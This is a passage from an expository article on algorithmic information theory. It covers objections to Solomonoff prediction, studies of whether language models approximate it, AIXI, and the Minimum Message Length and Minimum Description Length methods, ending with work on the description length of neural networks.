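K(P) depends on the choice of universal machine. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, considers a sequence of only zeros so far. In an ordinary programming language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. On what Neth calls a "gruesome" machine, which has different built-in operations, the second program is shorter, and after ten zeros the method may predict a 1. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, notes that a poor enough choice of machine can make the error bound arbitrarily large. Averaging over all universal machines does not remove the choice, because someone has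 to pick the weights, and Young proves that the average is again the universal prior of some single machine.

Solomonoff accepted this dependence on the choice of machine and called it a "Necessary Feature". In his view, a statistician puts prior knowledge into the method by choosing the machine. Someone who expects certain functions to matter in a field should add them to the machine's instructions, which shortens the programs that use them. He called the idea that one universal distribution serves for all problems a "half truth", because for most problems it would converge very slowly. This is a reasonable way to do statistics, but it means the theory alone doesn't determine what to believe.

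Other defenders reply that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. Universal priors for different machines dominate one another, so their predictions almost surely converge as the data grow. Neth grants this for the sake of argument but points out that it gives no reason to prefer one prediction over another after any finite number of observations. Sterkenburg adds that two suitably chosen machines can assign probabilities that differ by any factor to a sequence already observed.

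### No computable predictor is universal

M is uncomputable, like K. An algorithm can approximate M(x) from below by running more and more programs for longer. The prediction M(xy)/M(x) is harder to approximate, because the estimates of its numerator and denominator both keep rising, and any step may move their ratio further from its true value.

Solomonoff compared this with the square root of 2, which people used for centuries through approximations. He conceded that, unlike with the square root, we can never know a useful limit on the error when we approximate M. He thought this hardly mattered in practice, because users want to know how well an approximation predicts, and they can measure that on data.

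No computable predictor can learn every computable sequence, so every computable approximation to Solomonoff's predictor must fail on some of them. This follows from an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963 against the inductive logic of Rudolf Carnap, whose courses Solomonoff had attended. For any computable predictor, a program can build a sequence by repeatedly computing the predictor's probabilities for the next symbol and choosing a symbol with probability at most 1/2. The predictor then loses at least one bit on every symbol, however long the sequence runs. Because the sequence is computable, some other predictor gets every symbol right. Solomonoff's predictor can learn every computable sequence only because it is uncomputable.

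Neth draws on Putnam to argue that the two standard replies conflict. Defenders answer the worry that predictions depend on the choice of universal machine by appealing to convergence, and the worry about uncomputability by appealing to computable approximations. But these approximations need not converge with one another. Each gives probability zero to some infinite computable sequence, and another may give that same sequence a positive probability. For example, if one predictor always gives zero a probability of 1/2 and another always gives it a probability of 1, their predictions will differ forever on an endless run of zeros. One could admit only approximations that agree on what has probability zero, but they would then all rule out the same computable sequences in advance. Neth's argument does not settle how often reasonable approximations would disagree on real data.

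Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, calculate how much accuracy a predictor can lose by approximating the universal mixture. They assume that, on data generated by the mixture itself, the predictor's expected log loss exceeds the mixture's by at most η bits. The extra squared error, averaged over sources in proportion to their prior weights, is then at most a constant times η. On a single source P, however, it can be on the order of η × 2^K(P), which is about a million when η is 0.001 bits and K(P) is 30 bits.

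The proof that such errors can occur takes an opening sequence that has very low probability under the mixture and replaces many of the predictions after it with coin tosses. This hardly changes the average loss, because the opening almost never occurs, but it ruins the predictions for the source that always starts that way. Testing an approximation on available data, as Solomonoff recommended, would probably not reveal these errors.

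### Whether the theory justifies Occam's razor

Sterkenburg denies that the convergence theorem justifies a preference for simplicity. The theorem assumes that the source is computable, which is already a claim about the world. Beyond that, its proof needs only dominance, and weighting sources by program length is not the only way to get it. Any weighted average of all computable sources, with positive weights that add up to at most 1, predicts with an excess log loss of at most −log2 w on a source of weight w. Sterkenburg made a similar point in a 2016 article, *Solomonoff prediction and Occam's razor*.

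A defender can point out that some preference is unavoidable, because infinitely many weights with a finite sum must become small, and a weight w corresponds to a code length of −log2 w. Sterkenburg answers that this makes the razor too easy to satisfy, since every predictor then favors what is simple according to some code. A useful version would have to specify which code suits the world, and the theorem does not.

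A small experiment in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) fits this criticism. It gave several predictors the first 16 bits of each of 48 sequences, drawn from a collection of 11,250 simple rules, and tested them on the next 64. A mixture that gave equal weight to every rule consistent with the data predicted 74.8 per cent of the bits correctly. Weighting the rules by program length gave 65.4 per cent, and a small neural network trained on the same 16 bits got 54.4 per cent. Having the right rule among the candidates helped more than favouring short ones. However, the experiment used equal numbers of sequences from four families of rules, so short programs were not especially likely to be correct.

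The assumption about the world can be dropped if the theorem instead compares Solomonoff's predictor with computable predictors. On every sequence, its log loss exceeds that of any computable predictor by at most a constant, even if nature is not computable. But Solomonoff's predictor is not itself computable, so it is not usable if only computable methods count as usable. Sterkenburg concludes that there can be no universal prediction method, and that researchers do better to study which assumptions their learning algorithms make.

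### Do language models approximate it?

Language models are computable, so Putnam's argument applies to them and none can match Solomonoff's predictor on every computable sequence. Researchers dispute whether training brings them close to it in some weaker sense. Wan and Mei (2025), in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction*, argue that it does. They use a model and arithmetic coding to compress a string x, then build programs that decompress x and let the model continue it, each with a different random seed. The sum of 2^(−length) over these programs is computable and cannot exceed M(x), because M(x) includes all of them. Training shortens the compressed string and so raises the sum. Wan and Mei also show that, after rescaling, predictions from this sum approximate the model's next-token probabilities.

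The construction gives a lower bound on M(x) that rises with training, but it doesn't show that the bound is close to M(x), since all other programs for x contribute too. As Zenil and colleagues point out, a later version of the paper states this closeness as an assumption. A similar construction with gzip would also give a lower bound. Wan and Mei also build the trained parameters into the universal machine, so the parameters don't count toward the length of the programs. Sterkenburg's general objection to claims of approximation applies here. For any computable predictor, someone can choose a universal machine and a limit on computation that make it count as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor.

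By contrast, Zenil and colleagues argue that the distribution that minimises log loss is the distribution of the training data, and that nothing in this objective weights programs by length. They allow that a network might learn such a weighting anyway, for instance if its training data came from random programs. Li and Teng report that Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024) trained networks on such data for this purpose.

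Zenil and colleagues tested 26 existing models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. They compared the models with the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) code, a standard method that predicts each symbol from how often it has occurred so far. By dominance, a mixture that gives the KT code a weight of 0.10 has a code length at most log2(1/0.10) = 3.32 bits longer than the KT code's on any sequence. After 24 digits, every model exceeded this limit on its worst sequence. The code length was 4.5 bits longer than the KT code's for the best model, 36.5 for the median and 128 for the worst.

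The limit of 3.32 bits follows from the chosen weight of 0.10, which is not part of Solomonoff's predictor. That predictor is guaranteed to fall short of the KT code by no more than the length of a program for the code, which is more than 3.32 bits on any ordinary machine. Whether a model's shortfall stops growing is therefore more informative than whether it stays under 3.32 bits. Over 256 digits, the shortfalls of the three models nearest the limit settled at roughly 7 to 13 bits, as they would for a mixture that gave the KT code a smaller weight. The shortfalls of three other models kept growing, which is evidence against any fixed limit for those models, though no finite test can exclude one.

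The way Zenil and colleagues measured the models' predictions adds further doubt. They discarded the probability that a model gave to anything other than the three digits, up to 83 per cent of the total, and rescaled the rest. The three models that settled were also those with the most probability discarded. The results therefore show that these models lack one guarantee when used to predict digits in this format. They do not show how these models, or larger ones, compare with a universal predictor on text.

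### Adding actions and rewards

Hutter's AIXI, described at length in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005), extends Solomonoff's method to an agent that acts. The programs in the sum now represent possible environments. Each takes the agent's actions as input and returns observations and numerical rewards. AIXI keeps the programs that fit its history so far, weights them by 2^(−length), and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming that it will choose later actions in the same way. This leads to a definition of intelligence as the average reward an agent can collect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. AIXI is the most intelligent agent by that definition because it maximises this average. It is also uncomputable, and its behaviour depends on the choice of universal machine. Prediction, and with it compression,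 supplies AIXI's beliefs about what will follow from each action, while the rewards and the search for the best action are additions to Solomonoff's theory.

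## Minimum Message Length and Minimum Description Length: choosing models by total code length

Kolmogorov complexity and Solomonoff's predictor both range over every possible program, and no computer can calculate either. Minimum Message Length (MML) and Minimum Description Length (MDL) are statistical methods that also look for the shortest description of the data, but only among descriptions based on a chosen family of models, such as biased coins or polynomial curves. A statistician picks the family and compares the code lengths its models give. A computer can find the shortest description within such a family, or come close to it.

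As Grünwald points out in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the drawback is that some regular data will look random. Biased-coin models, for example, cannot compress the binary digits of pi. Jorma Rissanen, who invented MDL, accepted this and treated noise as relative to the models. In this view, calling data noisy means only that the models tried so far do not compress them, and another model might.

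### Two-part codes

Suppose that a sender wants to transmit some data D to a receiver. In a two-part code, the sender first states a model H and then states the data in a code designed for that model. The total length is

L(H) + L(D | H).

If the model assigns probability P(D | H) to the data, the ideal length of the data part is −log2 P(D | H), so a model that fits better makes that part shorter.

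Grünwald's standard example is a set of points scattered around a curve. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are points can pass through all of them, which leaves no errors to encode, but the sender has to state every coefficient. A straight line takes few bits to state but may leave large errors. The total code length is usually smallest for a curve in between. That curve also tends to predict new points better than the most complicated one, which overfits, meaning that it fits the random errors along with the pattern.

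### Minimum Message Length

Code length was first used as a practical criterion in biological classification. In *An information measure for classification*, Wallace and Boulton (1968) proposed that the best way to sort things into classes is the one that gives the shortest record of all their measurements. The record lists the average and spread of each measurement in each class, then gives each thing's class and the deviations of its measurements from the class averages. Adding classes makes the deviations smaller, but each new class needs its own description. The best number of classes is the one that minimizes the total length, so no arbitrary stopping rule is needed.

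They ran their program, SNOB, on a University of Sydney computer, using about 30 measurements of each of 217 seal skulls from six species, but not the animals' sex or place of capture. It found seven classes, which corresponded fairly closely to the males and females of the better-represented species. The program failed to separate two of the species, but Wallace and Boulton noted that people also have difficulty telling those skulls apart. It also grouped seven young males of another species with the females, which they resemble.

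According to Grünwald, Wallace developed the method without knowing of Kolmogorov complexity. Wallace later described it, in *False Oracles and SMML Estimators* (1996), as an application of Solomonoff's general approach.

The method is Bayesian, so each hypothesis has a prior probability P(H), its probability before anyone sees the data. Stating the hypothesis ideally takes −log2 P(H) bits, and the length of the whole message is

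−log2 P(H) − log2 P(D | H) = −log2 [P(H) × P(D | H)].

By Bayes' rule, the product in brackets is proportional to the probability of the hypothesis given the data, so the most probable hypothesis gives the shortest message. If a hypothesis is 1,024 times less probable than another before the data are seen, it must shorten the data part by more than 10 bits to give a shorter total message.

This works directly for a list of separate hypotheses, but a quantity such as an average can take any value in a range, and stating it exactly could take infinitely many digits. The sender has to round it. Suppose that a class contains n measurements with standard deviation σ, that their mean could lie anywhere in a range of width a, and that the sender rounds it to a grid with spacing b. Naming one of the a/b grid values takes log2(a/b) bits. Rounding also makes the model fit slightly worse, which lengthens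 the data part by about 0.06 × nb²/σ² bits on average. A coarser grid reduces the first cost and raises the second. Wallace and Boulton found that the sum is smallest when

b = σ√(12/n).

For 100 skulls whose lengths have a standard deviation of 10 millimetres, the best spacing is about 3.5 millimetres. If the mean could lie anywhere in a range of 100 millimetres, stating it at this spacing takes 4.9 bits. Stating it to the nearest hundredth of a millimetre would take 13.3 bits and save only about 0.7 bits in the data part. At the best spacing, the typical rounding error is 1 millimetre, the same as the statistical uncertainty in the mean of 100 skulls, so any further digits would mostly describe chance variation.

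### Minimum Description Length

Ten years later, Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, began with the number of digits needed to write down a series of observations. He found that minimising this number gives estimates of both how many parameters a model should have and their values. Grünwald reports that Rissanen drew on Kolmogorov's 1965 paper and on a model-selection criterion that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published in 1973, but did not know Solomonoff's work at the time.

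For many standard families with k parameters, the description length of n observations is approximately

−log2 P(D | best-fitting parameters) + (k/2) log2 n,

plus a constant that does not grow with n. Each parameter thus costs about half of log2 n bits. The reason is the same as for the seal skulls. With n observations, the uncertainty in a parameter shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the number of values worth distinguishing grows in proportion to √n, and log2 √n is half of log2 n.

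The table gives code lengths in bits, ignoring the constant, for two models of a series of coin tosses. The fair-coin model has no parameters and takes one bit per toss. The biased-coin model has one parameter, the probability of heads, which is set to the observed proportion of heads.

| Result | Fair coin | Biased coin: tosses | Biased coin: parameter | Biased coin: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
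| 700 heads in 1,000 | 1,000 | 881.3 | 5.0 | 886.3 |
| 520 heads in 1,000 | 1,000 | 998.8 | 5.0 | 1,003.8 |
| 5,200 heads in 10,000 | 10,000 | 9,988.5 | 6.6 | 9,995.1 |

The biased coin always fits at least as well as the fair one, so a statistician who looked only at fit would never choose the fair coin. At 520 heads, however, the better fit shortens the encoding of the data by only 1.2 bits, while stating the parameter takes 5 bits, so the fair coin gives the shorter description. The biased coin gives the shorter description once there are 542 heads. A fair coin strays that far from 500, in either direction, less than once in a hundred series. Occam's razor thus becomes a requirement that the extra parameter shorten the encoding of the data by more than 5 bits.

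With 10,000 tosses and the same 52 per cent of heads, the biased-coin model gives the shorter total code. The saving from encoding the tosses with this model grows in proportion to their number, but the length needed to state the bias grows only with the logarithm of that number, so more data can justify a more complex model.

At 700 heads, the saving is about 114 bits. So few strings can be shortened by that much that chance is not a credible explanation.

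### Codes that never state the parameters

Two-part codes waste some space. A sender could describe the same coin tosses with a bias of 0.70 or 0.71 but will only use the shorter message, so the other codeword goes unused. Rissanen later adopted one-part codes, which represent a whole family of models without specifying any one member.

One of these is the normalized maximum likelihood (NML) code. For each possible sequence of 1,000 tosses, take the probability given by the bias that fits that sequence best. These probabilities add up to about 40 instead of 1, because each sequence gets its own bias. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities that sum to 1, which define a code. Every sequence then takes log2 40, or about 5.3, more bits than it would if its best bias were known in advance. No code has a smaller worst-case excess, since shortening one codeword would require lengthening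 another.

The logarithm of the total measures the complexity of the family. Grünwald interprets the total as roughly the number of models in the family that one could distinguish using the data, so for 1,000 tosses there are about 40 distinguishable coins. Families with the same number of parameters can differ in complexity. Grünwald describes an experiment by Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt on two formulas from psychology, each with two parameters, that relate, for example, perceived brightness to the intensity of a light. The researchers generated small samples from Fechner's formula and found that Stevens's formula fitted better in 67 per cent of cases. Stevens's formula is more flexible, so the NML code adds more to its code length.

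Another one-part code predicts each observation with a model fitted to the earlier ones. After m tosses with h heads, it can give heads a probability of (h + ½)/(m + 1) on the next toss, and arithmetic coding turns the predictions into bits. This is the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, which Zenil and colleagues compared with language models. The sender never states a bias, but not knowing it makes the early predictions poor, which lengthens the message. At 700 heads, the extra length is again about 5.3 bits.

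Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, trace this approach to work by Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984. It gives MDL a meaning apart from saving space, because the family with the shortest code is the one whose predictions had the lowest total log loss when each prediction used only earlier data. The neural compressors that train on a file while compressing it work on the same principle.

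### Where the two methods differ

In simple problems, MML and MDL give nearly the same answers. Wallace and Dowe's *Refinements of MDL and MML Coding* (1999), part of a debate with Rissanen, compares MML's two-part code with a one-part code that uses the same prior. For 1,000 trials with an unknown probability of success, the two-part message is a quarter of a bit longer on average and at most about 1.6 bits longer.

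The methods have different aims, however. MML selects a fully specified model, such as a coin with a bias of 0.7, while MDL was designed to select a family of models. *Rejoinder*, Wallace and Dowe's reply to Rissanen and other commentators, calls this "a difference of objective, not a contradiction". Wallace and Dowe argue that removing all the waste from a two-part code also removes the justification for preferring one parameter value to another. Grünwald and Roos, who are less attached to two-part codes, report that a broader class of estimators needs no rounding and has the same guarantees of converging on the truth.

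MML and MDL disagree more deeply about priors. Wallace and Dowe think that every investigator starts with expectations and should state them. Rissanen wanted to avoid relying on such expectations, so MDL often derives its weights from the models themselves. For large samples, the NML code for coin tosses is almost the same as a Bayesian code with the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to parameter values that the data can determine precisely. Wallace and Dowe find this prior absurd as a statement of belief. They imagine someone inside a circular railway track, away from the centre, who wants to locate a train moving at constant speed. The Jeffreys prior makes the train more likely to be on the nearby stretch of track, merely because the observer can measure its position better there.

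Grünwald and Roos reply that such weights, which they call "luckiness functions", need not express beliefs. Giving a model a large weight means that the statistician will get good results from a small sample if that model predicts well, and will need more data otherwise. Grünwald and Roos concede that the choice of weights often has a subjective element.

MML minimises the expected message length, averaged over the prior, while MDL usually minimises the worst-case excess code length over the best model in hindsight. The worst case depends on data that might have occurred but did not, and Wallace and Dowe show that this can have strange consequences. In their example, an experiment is to stop after 100 successes or 3,000 trials, and it reaches 100 successes at trial 469. The experimenters then learn that the equipment would have broken after 500 trials. The NML code length changes substantially,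 although every observation is the same. With no limit on the number of trials, the NML total is infinite and the code does not exist. Grünwald and Roos acknowledge that this happens for most popular models with an unlimited range of outcomes, and use luckiness functions to make the total finite.

Rissanen justified using the worst case by arguing that statisticians should not assume that any of their models is true. But Grünwald and Roos report that both MDL and Bayesian methods, unless modified, can perform poorly when all the candidate models are wrong and some are still useful, which is the usual situation in practice. Avoiding the assumption of a true model is therefore not enough to ensure that a method works well when every model is wrong.

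### Why prefer the shorter description?

One objection to all such methods is that simplicity depends on the code, since a sender can give any chosen hypothesis a short codeword. Sterkenburg made a similar complaint about Solomonoff's theory. Grünwald accepts the objection to early versions of MDL, in which authors encoded hypotheses in whatever way seemed reasonable. He answers that they have no such freedom with the NML code, because the family of models determines it completely.

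This only moves the choice to how the families are defined. Wallace and Dowe point out that statisticians can divide the polynomials into families in several plausible ways. For example, x²³ is simpler than x³² if simplicity is measured by degree, but x³² is simpler if it is measured by the number of multiplications needed, because x³² takes five squarings and x²³ takes six multiplications. If there are infinitely many families, the sender also needs a code for naming them, which NML does not supply.

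A second objection is that the world may not be simple. Grünwald quotes the computer scientist Geoffrey Webb, who asked why simple models of a complex world would be useful. Grünwald answers that MDL is a strategy for learning from limited data and does not imply that simple models are more likely to be true. Suppose the real relationship is the exponential function plus noise, and the statistician considers only polynomials, none of which is correct. With few points, MDL selects a low degree. As points accumulate, the degree rises and the curve approaches the exponential.

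Grünwald argues for starting with simple models because a small family of them has few ways to fit data by accident. The error of its best member on past data is then a fair guide to that member's error on new data from the same source, even if the error is large. A very flexible family can fit past data almost perfectly and still predict badly. This is a good reason to prefer short descriptions when data are scarce, even if the world is not simple. The guarantee is weaker than that of Solomonoff's theorem, though, because a family with no good predictor will give poor predictions however carefully one chooses within it.

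### The description length of a neural network

Neural networks seem to contradict this approach. Many have more parameters than training examples, yet they often predict new data well. The formula of half of log2 n bits per parameter does not apply to them, because it assumes a fixed number of parameters and a growing amount of data. But a plain list of the network's parameters, usually called weights, would still take far too many bits.

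The list overstates the complexity of the function that the network computes. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) reviews methods that shorten the list, for example by storing weights at low precision or by letting training change them in only a few directions. A method that Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp published in 1993 uses fewer bits for weights whose exact values matter little, much as Wallace and Boulton rounded the average length of a skull. So far, none of these methods has led directly to a training penalty that reliably improves predictions on new data. One possible reason is that each captures only certain regularities in the weights, so a network that follows a simple rule may still get a long description.

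Shaw and colleagues proved that a description length without this defect exists for Transformer encoders, networks that read a whole input and can then classify it. In their setting, the sender and receiver both have the inputs, and the sender transmits the correct labels with a two-part code whose model part describes the network. The ideal is the smallest possible value of

K(f) − log2 P(labels | inputs, f),

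where f is any computable function that assigns probabilities to labels. As the network gets more layers and room for longer inputs, the shortest description under their scheme comes within a constant of this ideal, whatever the data.

The proof sets the weights so that the network simulates a universal machine. Adjustable tokens placed before the input encode the machine's program, and the remaining weights interpret it. The interpreter's description has a fixed length, so the description of the network is longer than the program only by a constant. Shaw and colleagues also proved the result for a description length that changes smoothly with the weights, as standard training methods require. This length is small when the weights cluster around a few shared values.

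These theorems concern the shortest description that exists, and training may not find it. Shaw and colleagues tested this on parity, which means deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Ordinary training from random weights gave perfect accuracy on the training data but only 56.4 per cent on a test of whether the network could handle other lengths, where guessing would score about 50. Training on the new objective raised this to 60.4 per cent, and the resulting network took 2.8 million bits to describe. When they instead started from weights they had worked out by hand, the description took about 870 bits and accuracy on the same test was 100 per cent.

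The objective therefore ranked the network that had the general rule far ahead of the one that did not, but the optimiser never got near it from a random start. In a smaller network trained to copy its input, Shaw and colleagues found a possible cause. The clusters of weight values merged into one early on [...]
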